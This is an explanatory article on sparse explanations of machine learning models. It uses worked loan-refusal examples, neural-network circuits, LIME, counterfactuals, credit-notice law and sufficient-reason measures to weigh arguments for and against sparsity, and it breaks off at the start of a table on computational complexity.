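# Sparse explanations of machine learning models and whether sparsity is justified

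## What a sparse explanation is

A sparse explanation of a machine learning model accounts for something the model did by naming a few factors and leaving out the rest. For example, a bank might give three reasons for refusing a loan, though its model may take in dozens of facts about each applicant. A researcher might trace a language model's answer to a dozen of its vast number of neurons. A dense explanation names most of the available factors.

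Sparse explanations belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the study of methods that let people see why a model produced a given output. Some of the demand for them comes from the law. US lenders that reject an application must send the applicant a notice with the reasons for the rejection, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the key factors that hurt the score.

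The word "sparse" comes from mathematics, where a list of numbers is sparse if most of its entries are zero. The basic measure is L0, the count of non-zero entries, so the list (0, 3, 0, 0, −1) has an L0 of 2. L0 doesn't depend on how large the entries are, but some other measures do. Researchers disagree about whether explanations of models should be sparse, partly because they count different things.

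### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model takes in eight facts about an applicant. Each is an input feature, meaning one variable that the model receives (for a model that reads text, the input features are words or pieces of words; for images, they may be pixels). The lender compares every applicant with a typical approved applicant, whose score is 1, and approves anyone whose score is above 0. The model is linear, so each input adds its own amount to the score and the amounts do not interact:

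score = 1 + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₈, where cⱼ = wⱼ × (applicant's value − typical value)

The weight wⱼ is the same for every applicant, but the contribution cⱼ depends on how far the applicant differs from the typical one. For example, one applicant has no credit history but has a late payment on a phone bill. Her contributions are as follows.

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| No credit history | −2.4 |
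| High debt | −0.8 |
| A late payment | −0.5 |
| Income | +0.6 |
| Savings | +0.2 |
| Short job tenure | −0.1 |
| Two other inputs | 0 each |

The contributions sum to −3.0, so her score is −2.0 and the lender refuses the loan.

Each number in the table is an attribution, the amount one factor contributed to one output. An input with an attribution of zero can still be important. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction for linear models generally. The two inputs at 0 may have large weights, but they contribute nothing here because this applicant matches the typical one on both.

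Six of the eight attributions are non-zero, so the full explanation is dense, and a lender who wants a sparse one has to leave some out. Suppose the lender gives only the largest attribution, "no credit history", as the reason. That reason is true. With a typical credit history and everything else unchanged, the applicant's score would have been +0.4 and she would have got the loan. But the explanation doesn't show how narrow that margin is. If she built up a typical credit history while her income fell to the typical level, she would lose the 0.6 that her income had added, and the lender would refuse her again at −0.2.

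If the lender gives three reasons, it adds the high debt and the late payment, and the list then covers 3.7 of the 3.8 points that counted against her. She learns more, but she could easily draw the wrong lesson, because a list of reasons without sizes makes them look equal. If she paid off the debt and cleared the late payment, her score would still be −0.7. The list also leaves out her income and savings, which added 0.8 points. Without these and the small item for job tenure, her score would have been −2.7.

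Both letters are accurate in what they state. This kind of accuracy is called faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, rather than how convincing it looks. "Short job tenure" might strike the applicant as a sensible reason for refusal, yet correcting it would move her score only from −2.0 to −1.9. Anyone with the table can check this in a linear model. Mucsányi and colleagues treat faithfulness and simplicity as separate virtues of an explanation and expect them to conflict in larger models, because a full neural network is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself but nobody can read it, while a short linear summary is readable but cannot be right for every input.

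### Inside a neural network

A neural network also computes weighted sums, but in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier layers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with every input even though the weights stay fixed after training. In a language model, the final layer gives a score to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of such models: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process it within a position.

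Because of the non-linear steps, researchers cannot read off a table of contributions. They look instead for internal features, which are properties that the network seems to represent, such as "this text is about Texas". They usually take an internal feature to be a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons, but usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), one recent attempt to clarify the term, lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called "features". Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion of a feature "fuzzy". One complication is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more internal features than it has dimensions. Researchers train small auxiliary networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate those features.

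A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out one behaviour. The standard test is ablation: the researcher removes a part by setting its activation to zero, or to its average, and observes what changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran such tests on grammatical agreement. After "The parents", the language model Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They held every MLP neuron outside a proposed circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

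faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the scores of the two verbs, and "nothing" means that all the neurons under study are ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the whole preference. The opposite test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, so a good circuit should give a value near 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests.

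In a smaller case from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the behaviour was predicting the word "eat". With all other neurons set to zero, eleven neurons kept 95% of the probability the full model gave that word. When the researchers zeroed those eleven and left the rest running, a fifth of the probability remained, so the other neurons could partly produce the prediction without them. The researchers repeated the search on 15 more examples, and in 14 of them a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95%.

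Such results depend on how the researcher ablates and on the inputs used. Setting activations to zero is simple, but Arora and colleagues note that it may push a network into states it does not enter in normal use. If a behaviour disappears when a feature is removed, the feature was necessary under the conditions of the test, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that another feature might compensate on different inputs.

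The size of a circuit also depends on when researchers stop adding connections. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), faithfulness rises quickly with the first connections but reaches 1 only after many minor ones are added, so researchers commonly stop slightly below 1. The lender made a similar choice by stopping at three reasons and leaving out job tenure.

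### Three places where sparsity can lie

The term "sparse" can describe different things. One is the statement given to a person, such as a letter that gives one reason. Another is the set of inputs that accounts for one decision, which is sparse when the decision depends on a single input. A third is the model's own computation, such as a circuit of eleven neurons. Any of these can be sparse while the others are dense.

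A statement can be sparse even when the model and the decision it explains are not. Suppose a second applicant falls a little short of the typical one on all eight inputs, and each contributes −0.3. Her score is −1.4, and five of the eight inputs would have to return to typical values before the lender approved her. The model has a non-zero weight on every input, and all eight contributed equally to the decision. The lender can still give her a single reason, which would be true but would cover only one eighth of what counted against her.

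Research on language models also produces sparse explanations. To explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues drew a diagram with a few boxes, in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" lead to "say Austin". They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million internal features, pruned the result for this one prompt and grouped the remaining features by hand. The diagram has some experimental support, since suppressing the "Dallas" group in the real model made it name other state capitals. But it is short partly because of choices the researchers made. They describe such diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

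A single decision can be sparse even when the model is not. The model may weight all eight of the first loan applicant's inputs, but changing one reverses her refusal. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this decision sparsity and measure it by resetting a person's inputs to typical values and finding the smallest number of resets that reverses the prediction. On a German credit dataset, reversing a prediction took between 1.6 and 1.7 resets on average in each of three standard models that used up to all 20 inputs.

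They also counted in the other direction, starting from a typical person and copying in the individual's own values until the prediction changed. On census data about income, a linear model with 88% of its weights at zero needed about two values on average. Linear models they trained specifically for decision sparsity needed exactly one, even though none of their weights were zero, so sparse decisions do not require a sparse model. Sparse decisions are not guaranteed on every dataset, though. On one home-equity credit dataset, the average number of resets was about 4. All these counts depend on whom the researcher treats as typical, and they make the most sense for tables of data in which each column means something by itself.

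The remaining case is a sparse computation that draws on many inputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero; in the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. One task was to close a list with a single bracket if it was flat and a double bracket if it was nested. The circuit in their diagram has 7 nodes and 4 connections. (They had removed some redundant parts by hand, and their account passes over a further 59 channels and neurons.) It works in three steps:

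1. A detector becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model closes with a double bracket if the average is high enough.

Every token affects that average, including tokens that are not brackets, because each one adds to the number the head divides by. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by fooling the model. A very long nested list diluted the average, and the model closed it as if it were flat. Stray opening brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list as if it were nested. A complete list of the inputs behind one prediction would therefore include every token in the context, even though the computation has few parts and its rule can be stated in one sentence.

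### Five arguments for sparsity and one against

The reasons people give for wanting sparse explanations concern different places on this map, and evidence for one does little for another.

- The argument from the audience is that people can take in and use only a few reasons, which is a claim about readers and needs experiments on readers.
- The argument from sufficiency is that a few facts often settle a decision whatever the other inputs are, which one can check model by model, and Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, object that exact explanations of this kind often name too many features for people to use.
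- The argument from simplicity is that a shorter explanation is more likely to be true, which depends on what the world or the model is like; *Causality in the human niche* (2025) offers one possible ground, that causal interactions really are typically sparse.
- The argument from design is that developers should build models that are sparse from the start, so that the short explanation is also the exact one, and its test is how much accuracy or computing power this costs.
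- The argument from the network is that trained models already compute with few active parts, which only measurements inside those models can establish.
- The argument against is that a learned computation may have no short description, a possibility that Gao and colleagues themselves allow for complex tasks in more capable models, and that successes on simple tasks cannot rule out.

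## The argument from the audience: people can use only a few reasons

The argument from the audience is based on what people want from an explanation, so it would hold even if no model were sparse. A refused applicant may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these three aims for explanations of automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and argued that none of them requires explaining how the model works inside. Even the small network in one of their examples had 941 weights, and the applicant could do nothing with a list of them. On this view, the length of an explanation should depend on how much the reader can take in, even if a longer one would also be true.

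Supporters of this view rely on research into how people explain things to each other, and on research into memory.

### How people choose causes

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He argued that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Two of his main findings are that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and that they select one or two of an event's many causes.

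Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by five features. Three of its categories look like this:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If someone asks why a picture shows a beetle instead of a fly, the complete answer is the number of eyes, the only difference between them. If the question is why it shows a spider instead of a beetle, the complete answer has four facts, but in the dialogue Miller wrote for this case, the program mentions only the legs. The contrast shortens an answer by removing only facts that make no difference, whereas selecting from the remaining facts leaves out some that do. In the refused loan example, comparing the applicant with a typical approved applicant removed two of her eight inputs,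 and the lender still had to choose among the other six.

Miller restricted his survey mainly to everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, so it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know how a network works in general. He also reported that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so the causes they usually select may not be the ones that would serve them best.

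Miller also found that explanation is social and often part of a conversation. In his example dialogue, the person asks three more questions after the first short answer, including how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. A short answer does less harm when the listener can ask for more, but a rejected applicant usually gets only a letter.

### The appeal to memory

Many papers on explainable AI cite a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, which put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan, another psychologist, later lowered the estimate to about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Wachter and colleagues used Miller's article to question whether anyone could explain the logic of a network with more than ten million parameters in a way people would understand. Koriche and colleagues cite it along with later work suggesting that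 people can handle only four or five variables at once if the variables interact.

A typical memory-span experiment measures how many unrelated digits or words a person can hold in mind for a few seconds, by asking them to repeat a list straight after hearing it. An applicant reading a refusal letter can reread it and group related reasons, such as "high debt" and "a late payment", into one thought about money trouble. This suggests that she could manage more than four reasons. But she also has to weigh the reasons against each other and work out what to do about them, which is harder than repeating them, so the useful number might be smaller.

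Applying findings about memory to explanations is therefore an inference. The findings make it plausible that people can use only a limited number of reasons, but they don't establish that the limit is four or seven. Testing the inference requires experiments with people who read and use explanations.

### LIME: setting the length for the reader

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, turns the reader's limit into a number, K. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single prediction of any model, using nothing except the model's outputs. For a text classifier it works as follows:

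1. Represent the text by the words it contains. (For an image, LIME uses patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make thousands of variants of the text, each with a random selection of the words removed.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to its closeness to the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A variant at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.
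5. Select K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear model to those K words, so that each word gets a number for how much it pushed the prediction up or down.

Steps 5 and 6 are a fast approximation to this problem:

minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where g is linear and has at most K non-zero weights

Here z is a variant, π(z) is its closeness weight, f(z) is the classifier's output and g(z) is the linear model's output. The sum measures how badly the linear model fits the classifier near the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that the limit K could be "as big as the user can handle", though they kept it constant in their experiments. The formula does not tie K to the number of words the classifier uses.

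A short list can still be very useful. A classifier in the LIME paper sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on the test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction named words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A few such words are enough for a developer to see that the classifier relied on an accident of the dataset and that its test accuracy was misleading.

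LIME can also fail in ways that a larger K would not fix. If a classifier labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, no patch of the image can explain the label. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even among close variants of the input, no linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that one can measure how well the linear model fits the sampled variants and show the result to the user.

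### What five features leave out

Koriche and colleagues measured how much error results from limiting an explanation to a fixed size. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant, and the explanation lists her income and her low debt ratio. The model might still refuse 2% of random variants of her application that match on both points. That share is the explanation's relevance error. For explanations that give each feature a weight, a variant matches if the weighted total stays the same.

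They trained neural networks on 16 public datasets, converted every input into yes-or-no features and explained ten cases from each dataset with at most five non-zero weights. To make the variants, they flipped each feature with a probability of about 27%. They compared LIME with their own methods, one of which uses an exact optimiser to search for the best five weights. These are the average relevance errors on three of the classification datasets:

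| Dataset | Yes-or-no features | Exact optimiser | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Adult | 42 | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Nomao | 149 | 22.5% | 40.5% |

Errors varied widely between cases from the same dataset, but LIME's average error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the fact that their methods, unlike LIME, require the weights to add up to the prediction being explained. LIME's total missed the prediction in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases it was off by more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are −1 and +1. The comparison somewhat favours their methods, since relevance is the quantity their framework targets. LIME often had the lower average error over the whole neighbourhood of a case.

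On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, the error of their own methods stopped falling at between 1,000 and 5,000 variants. The remaining error came from describing the network with a linear formula of five terms. When they let the linear formula spread its weight over many features, its average squared error over the neighbourhood fell from 0.224 to 0.124 on Nomao and from 0.152 to 0.114 on Adult. The limit of five terms therefore accounted for a little under half of that error on Nomao and a quarter on Adult, and most of the rest probably came from the formula being linear.

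This is a problem for anyone who chooses the number of reasons only by how many the reader can use. Five weights almost completely explained the credit decisions, but on Nomao the network decided differently in more than a fifth of the matching variants. The two explanations would look equally authoritative to a reader unless the error was shown beside them.

### Counterfactuals that change few inputs

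A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. To find such a change, they search for an altered input x′ that solves

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, f is the model, y′ is the output she wants and d is the distance between the real and the altered data. They increase λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. Their distance is

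d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the inputs. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, meaning the median distance of people's values from the middle value. Dividing by it puts income and years of employment on one scale, and makes a change count for more if the input rarely varies. A distance that adds up the absolute sizes of changes is called an L1 distance.

A search that minimizes L1 distance tends to change few inputs. Each unit of change to an input adds the same distance however many came before it, so the search puts the whole change into the input that adds the most points per unit. Suppose the refused applicant needs 2 more points. One scaled unit of improvement in her credit history adds 1 point, and one unit of debt reduction adds half a point. She could improve her credit history by 2 units, which is a distance of 2. Reducing her debt alone would take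 a distance of 4, and any mixture of the two would fall in between.

If the distance squares each change instead, the credit-history plan has a distance of 4. Improving credit history by 1.6 units and debt by 0.8 gives a shorter distance, 2.56 + 0.64 = 3.2. With squaring, the first small step on any input adds almost nothing to the distance and each later step adds more, so the search spreads the change across inputs. Adding up absolute changes, as L1 does, doesn't have this effect. The lasso in LIME produces zeros for the same reason, since it penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. L1 doesn't count inputs directly, though. If credit history could improve by only 1 unit, the search would have to change debt too.

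Wachter and colleagues tried both kinds of distance on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With the squared distance, raising his predicted grade to the average meant changing his earlier grades to 2.9 and his test score to 34.1. With the L1 distance, only his test score changed, to 34.9.

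The same experiment shows that a short counterfactual can omit a feature the model uses. That student was recorded as white, and his explanation mentioned only the test. For a student recorded as black, the counterfactual raised the test score and also changed the race to white. The network used race for everyone, but a white student could not have learned this from his own explanation alone. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

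Counting changes to the raw inputs doesn't make sense for images, because people don't think in pixels. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) hold that sparsity makes a counterfactual image understandable, but they want the few changes to be in features that mean something to the viewer. Their example is a portrait on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the classifier's decision might be a faint alteration of unrelated pixels. They would prefer a larger change to the mouth that a person can see and describe. Their method also prevents each new counterfactual from repeating an earlier change, so the viewer gets several short explanations of one decision.

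### How many reasons the law asks for

US credit law contains a version of the argument from the audience. Regulation B requires notices of credit refusal to give the principal reasons. The official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't set a number but says that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". That passage was still in the commentary in August 2026, and it cites no research for the figure.

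The Fair Credit Reporting Act is stricter, limiting the key factors disclosed for a credit score to four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that in practice lenders also keep to four reasons under Regulation B.

Under the commentary, however, a lender may not replace an obscure reason with one that is easier to understand. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. It must name such a reason even if the applicant would not see the connection with creditworthiness; the commentary's example is the age of a car. If a bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the letter must mention the bankruptcy.

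On the other hand, the letter may give very little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A counterfactual would give the applicant more information, since it has to include the direction and size of the change.

The rules are also loose about which reasons are the principal ones. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. The commentary accepts at least two methods for credit scores. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and then report the largest shortfalls. For the applicant with no credit history, suppose the averages are these:

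| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Late payment | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Compared with people who just passed, she falls short by 0.2 on debt and 0.4 on the late payment. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 0.6 on debt and 0.1 on the late payment. If the lender gives two reasons and the first is her missing credit history, the second will be the late payment if it compares her with people who just passed and debt if it compares her with all applicants, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

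### Who chooses the reasons

Barocas and colleagues object mainly to this freedom. If an explanation has to be partial for the reader's sake, someone must choose which part she sees, usually the company that made the decision. They argue that a rule meant to give applicants some power therefore also gives lenders a new power, which lenders may use in their own interest.

Loans, for example, have different interest rates, so a counterfactual has to target a particular rate. A lender could describe the changes that would qualify an applicant for an expensive loan, because that loan is the most profitable. The applicant might never learn that different changes would have qualified her for a cheap one.

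Less deliberate choices also affect what a lender recommends. Based on its own data, one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor might use $10,000, so the two could recommend different changes to the same applicant. Leaving out a factor can mislead her too. If the lender tells her to earn more but doesn't mention length of employment, she may move to a better-paid job, lose credit for her years in the old one and be refused again.

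Counterfactuals come from a search for the easiest changes, so they tend to omit whatever the applicant cannot change, even if it dominated the decision. A list of principal reasons is more likely to include it because the list shows her largest shortfalls. She needs that information if she suspects discrimination, but the list may give her nothing to act on.

One reply is to let the applicant choose. Wachter and colleagues already recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and other researchers have proposed interactive tools that let applicants try out changes. Barocas and colleagues accept that this uses what applicants know about their own lives. They object that enough counterfactuals would reveal the whole model, so companies that want to keep it secret are unlikely to offer them. The reply also weakens the argument it is meant to defend, that people can use only a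 few reasons, because ten short explanations together give the applicant as much to take in as a long one.

Another reply is that a lender with more information could pick the reasons that suit each applicant. It would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which Barocas and colleagues regard as a serious invasion of privacy. They concede that someone who finds the complete model overwhelming might reasonably accept the trade. People give lawyers private information and let them make decisions, and nobody thinks they lose their autonomy by doing so. But a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no legal duty to act in the interest of the person who provides the information.

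The claim about readers still holds, since a complete list would overwhelm most of them. But the objection shows that a limit of four settles only how many reasons the lender may give. To choose which ones, the lender has to rely on the duties of accuracy and completeness, and the two permitted comparisons show that more than one letter can satisfy those duties.

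## The argument from sufficiency: a few facts can settle a decision

Supporters of the argument from sufficiency say that a lender can often shorten a letter for the reader's sake without leaving out facts that affected the decision, because most inputs make no difference to a particular decision. If a bank refuses every bankrupt applicant, the bankruptcy fully explains the refusal, whatever the applicant's income and savings, so an explanation that mentions only the bankruptcy is both short and exact.

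How often a few facts settle a decision depends on how researchers treat the inputs that the explanation leaves out. They can let these inputs take any value, draw them at random or set them to typical values. A single fact may settle a decision under one of these treatments but not under another.

### Sufficient reasons

The strictest definition lets the other inputs take any value. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for a model's decision f(x) if

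f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on S

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets a model reject papers. An author learns that the model rejected her paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two facts are a sufficient reason, because the model would reject any paper with both, whatever else was in it. All the inputs together are always a sufficient reason too, so a sufficient reason tells the author something only if it is small. Researchers therefore look for a minimal one, which stops being sufficient if any of its inputs is dropped. They call it an abductive explanation or, borrowing a term from logic, a prime implicant.

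The counterpart of a sufficient reason is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed while all the others stayed the same. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, describe abductive explanations, which are sufficient reasons, as answers to "why is the prediction k?" and contrastive ones as answers to how the prediction could be changed. Any sufficient reason must share at least one input with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the inputs in the contrastive explanation could reverse the decision while every input in the sufficient reason stayed fixed, so the reason would not be sufficient.

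### One refusal, ten reasons

To find sufficient reasons for the refused loan, one needs to know how good each input could possibly be. Suppose the limits are these:

| Input | Her contribution | Highest possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit history | −2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| High debt | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A late payment | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Income | +0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Short job tenure | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
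| Savings | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two other inputs | 0 each | 0.1 each | 0.1 each |

An applicant with the best possible value on every input would score 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. Fixing an input at this applicant's value lowers that best case by the difference in the last column. Fixing only her missing credit history lowers it to +0.4, so some people without a credit history do get the loan, and this fact alone is not a sufficient reason for refusal. Fixing her debt as well lowers the best case to −0.5, and fixing her late payment instead of her debt lowers it to −0.1. Her missing credit history therefore guarantees refusal when combined with either her debt or her late payment, but no single input guarantees it.

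So there are two exact explanations of the same length. If the lender writes only that her missing credit history and high debt were enough for a refusal, she could easily conclude that the late payment didn't matter, although it would have been enough in place of the debt. A lender that also sells debt-consolidation loans has a motive to prefer this explanation, and the definition of a sufficient reason allows it. Because there are only two pairs here, the lender could instead report both, as "no credit history, together with either high debt or a late payment".

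Many more reasons qualify if the lender asks only for a minimal reason, not the shortest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, calling an explanation "minimum" only if no other has fewer features. The refused applicant has ten minimal sufficient reasons: two with two inputs, seven with three and one with four. All ten include her credit history, because a change to that input alone could reverse the decision.

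Some of the ten would make strange letters. One would list her missing credit history, her income and her savings. Together these give a best case of −0.1, so they guarantee refusal, and none of the three can be dropped. But her income and savings counted in her favour, and they are in the list because fixing them rules out even better values.

Canizales and colleagues encountered the same problem on a larger scale. They explained image classifiers with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest", each represented by a direction in the network's activations. A set of concepts is sufficient if erasing all the others leaves the prediction unchanged. With one of their search and erasure methods, they found an average of 88 minimal sufficient sets per image for misclassified trucks, 714 for correctly classified cats and more than 10,000 for satellite pictures of lakes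 misclassified as pasture.

Canizales and colleagues cut these numbers down by looking for explanations that recur across images. In the four groups of images they report on most fully, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image, given the right erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts also applied to more images than longer ones did, which they take as support for parsimony. Part of that result follows from the definition, though, because they count only minimal sets, so a set of three concepts doesn't count for any image on which two of the three are enough.

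### Facts that settle a decision most of the time

A sufficient reason must hold even for the most unusual combination of the other inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the designers of LIME, relaxed this requirement in 2018 with a method called anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "no credit history", under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. They measure this by the rule's precision:

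precision(S) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same values as x on S

Here z is a random variant of the input. The user sets a precision threshold, such as 95%, and the method looks for the rule that applies to the most cases among those that reach the threshold. For an explanation that only lists features, the relevance error that Koriche and colleagues measured is one minus this precision.

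Suppose each of the refused applicant's other seven inputs independently takes either her value or its best value, with equal probability. Of the 128 combinations, 9 lead to approval, so "no credit history" has a precision of 93%. It is a valid anchor at a threshold of 90%, but at 95% the lender has to add at least one more fact. If each input took its best value only one time in ten, the precision would be above 99.99%, and one fact would be enough for almost any threshold. The model is the same in both cases, and the number of facts changes only because the researcher made a different assumption about what other applicants are like.

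### Counting resets: the Sparse Explanation Value

Sun and colleagues call their measure of decision sparsity the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). SEV− is the smallest number of a person's values that must be reset to typical ones to reverse a prediction. SEV+ is the smallest number of the person's own values that must be given to an otherwise typical person to produce the same prediction. A program can find either one by trying each input alone, then every pair, and so on until the prediction changes.

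Both measures equal 1 for the refused applicant. Resetting her credit history raises her score to +0.4, and a typical applicant without a credit history would score 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. An SEV+ of 1 is a much weaker claim than a sufficient reason with one input, since it concerns only people who are typical in every other way.

Sun and colleagues computed both versions on six datasets. These are the averages for linear models trained with a penalty that shrinks weights but leaves almost all of them non-zero:

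| Dataset | What the model predicts | Inputs | SEV+ | SEV− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Risk of default | 20 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| FICO | Payment 90 days late | 23 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 14 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | Return to hospital | 33 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 14 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The two versions can differ greatly on the same data. In MIMIC-III, an intensive-care dataset, giving a typical patient more than four of a real patient's values was necessary to make the model predict death, while resetting about one of the real patient's values was enough to remove that prediction. The model predicted death when several bad signs occurred together, and nearly all of them were necessary. In the FICO data on home-equity credit, one bad value made an otherwise typical borrower look risky,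 but real risky borrowers tended to have several. Reporting only the smaller number makes the decision look simpler than it was.

Resetting the inputs with the largest attributions first can take more resets than necessary to reverse a prediction. On the COMPAS data, Sun and colleagues took a model made of many small decision trees and reset its inputs in the order given by LIME or by SHAP, another attribution method. Reversing a prediction took about half of the seven inputs, compared with an average of 1.1 when they searched all combinations. In the lender's linear model, resetting the largest negative contribution first always takes the fewest resets, but this can fail when inputs interact.

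An explanation must sometimes leave out certain facts, because people cannot change them or because relying on them would be improper. When Sun and colleagues excluded sex and age from the explanations of a linear model on the COMPAS data, 34% of the predictions had no explanation, because resetting every other input didn't reverse them. They retrained the model to avoid this and reduced the share to 3%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

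### Moving the reference

An explanation can be sparse and true but still absurd if its reference, the typical person used for the comparison, is badly chosen. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a lender who tells a 21-year-old that she would get the loan if her credit history were 15 years long instead of three. This is impossible, because she would have needed credit at the age of six. The reference was the average of all approved applicants, who are mostly older.

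They proposed three ways to choose better references:

- Sort the people with the opposite prediction into clusters, and compare each person with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- Let the reference move slightly, within a fixed limit, to a point where the model's opposite prediction is firmer.
- In a decision tree, treat every leaf with the opposite prediction as a possible reference. The SEV is then 1 whenever a single wrong turn on the person's path would have led straight to such a leaf.

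For one applicant in the FICO data, the average reference gave an explanation with three changes. The nearest cluster also gave three, but with different target values. The flexible reference gave two, and the tree-based method gave one: raising the share of accounts never in arrears from 90% to 100%.

A distant reference generally requires fewer changes, because a person who takes on even one value from a very safe borrower gains a lot. Closer references are more realistic but can need more changes. On the COMPAS, German Credit and Diabetes data, however, clustering sometimes produced both closer references and shorter explanations. Sun and colleagues want a domain expert to be able to check the list of references before anyone uses it. If the expert doesn't work for the lender, this would limit the lender's freedom to choose the reference that gives the most convenient letter.

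### How hard it is to find the shortest reason

Barceló and colleagues studied how the computation needed to find such explanations grows with the size of the model. They compared decision diagrams (which include decision trees), linear models and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs.

| Task | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
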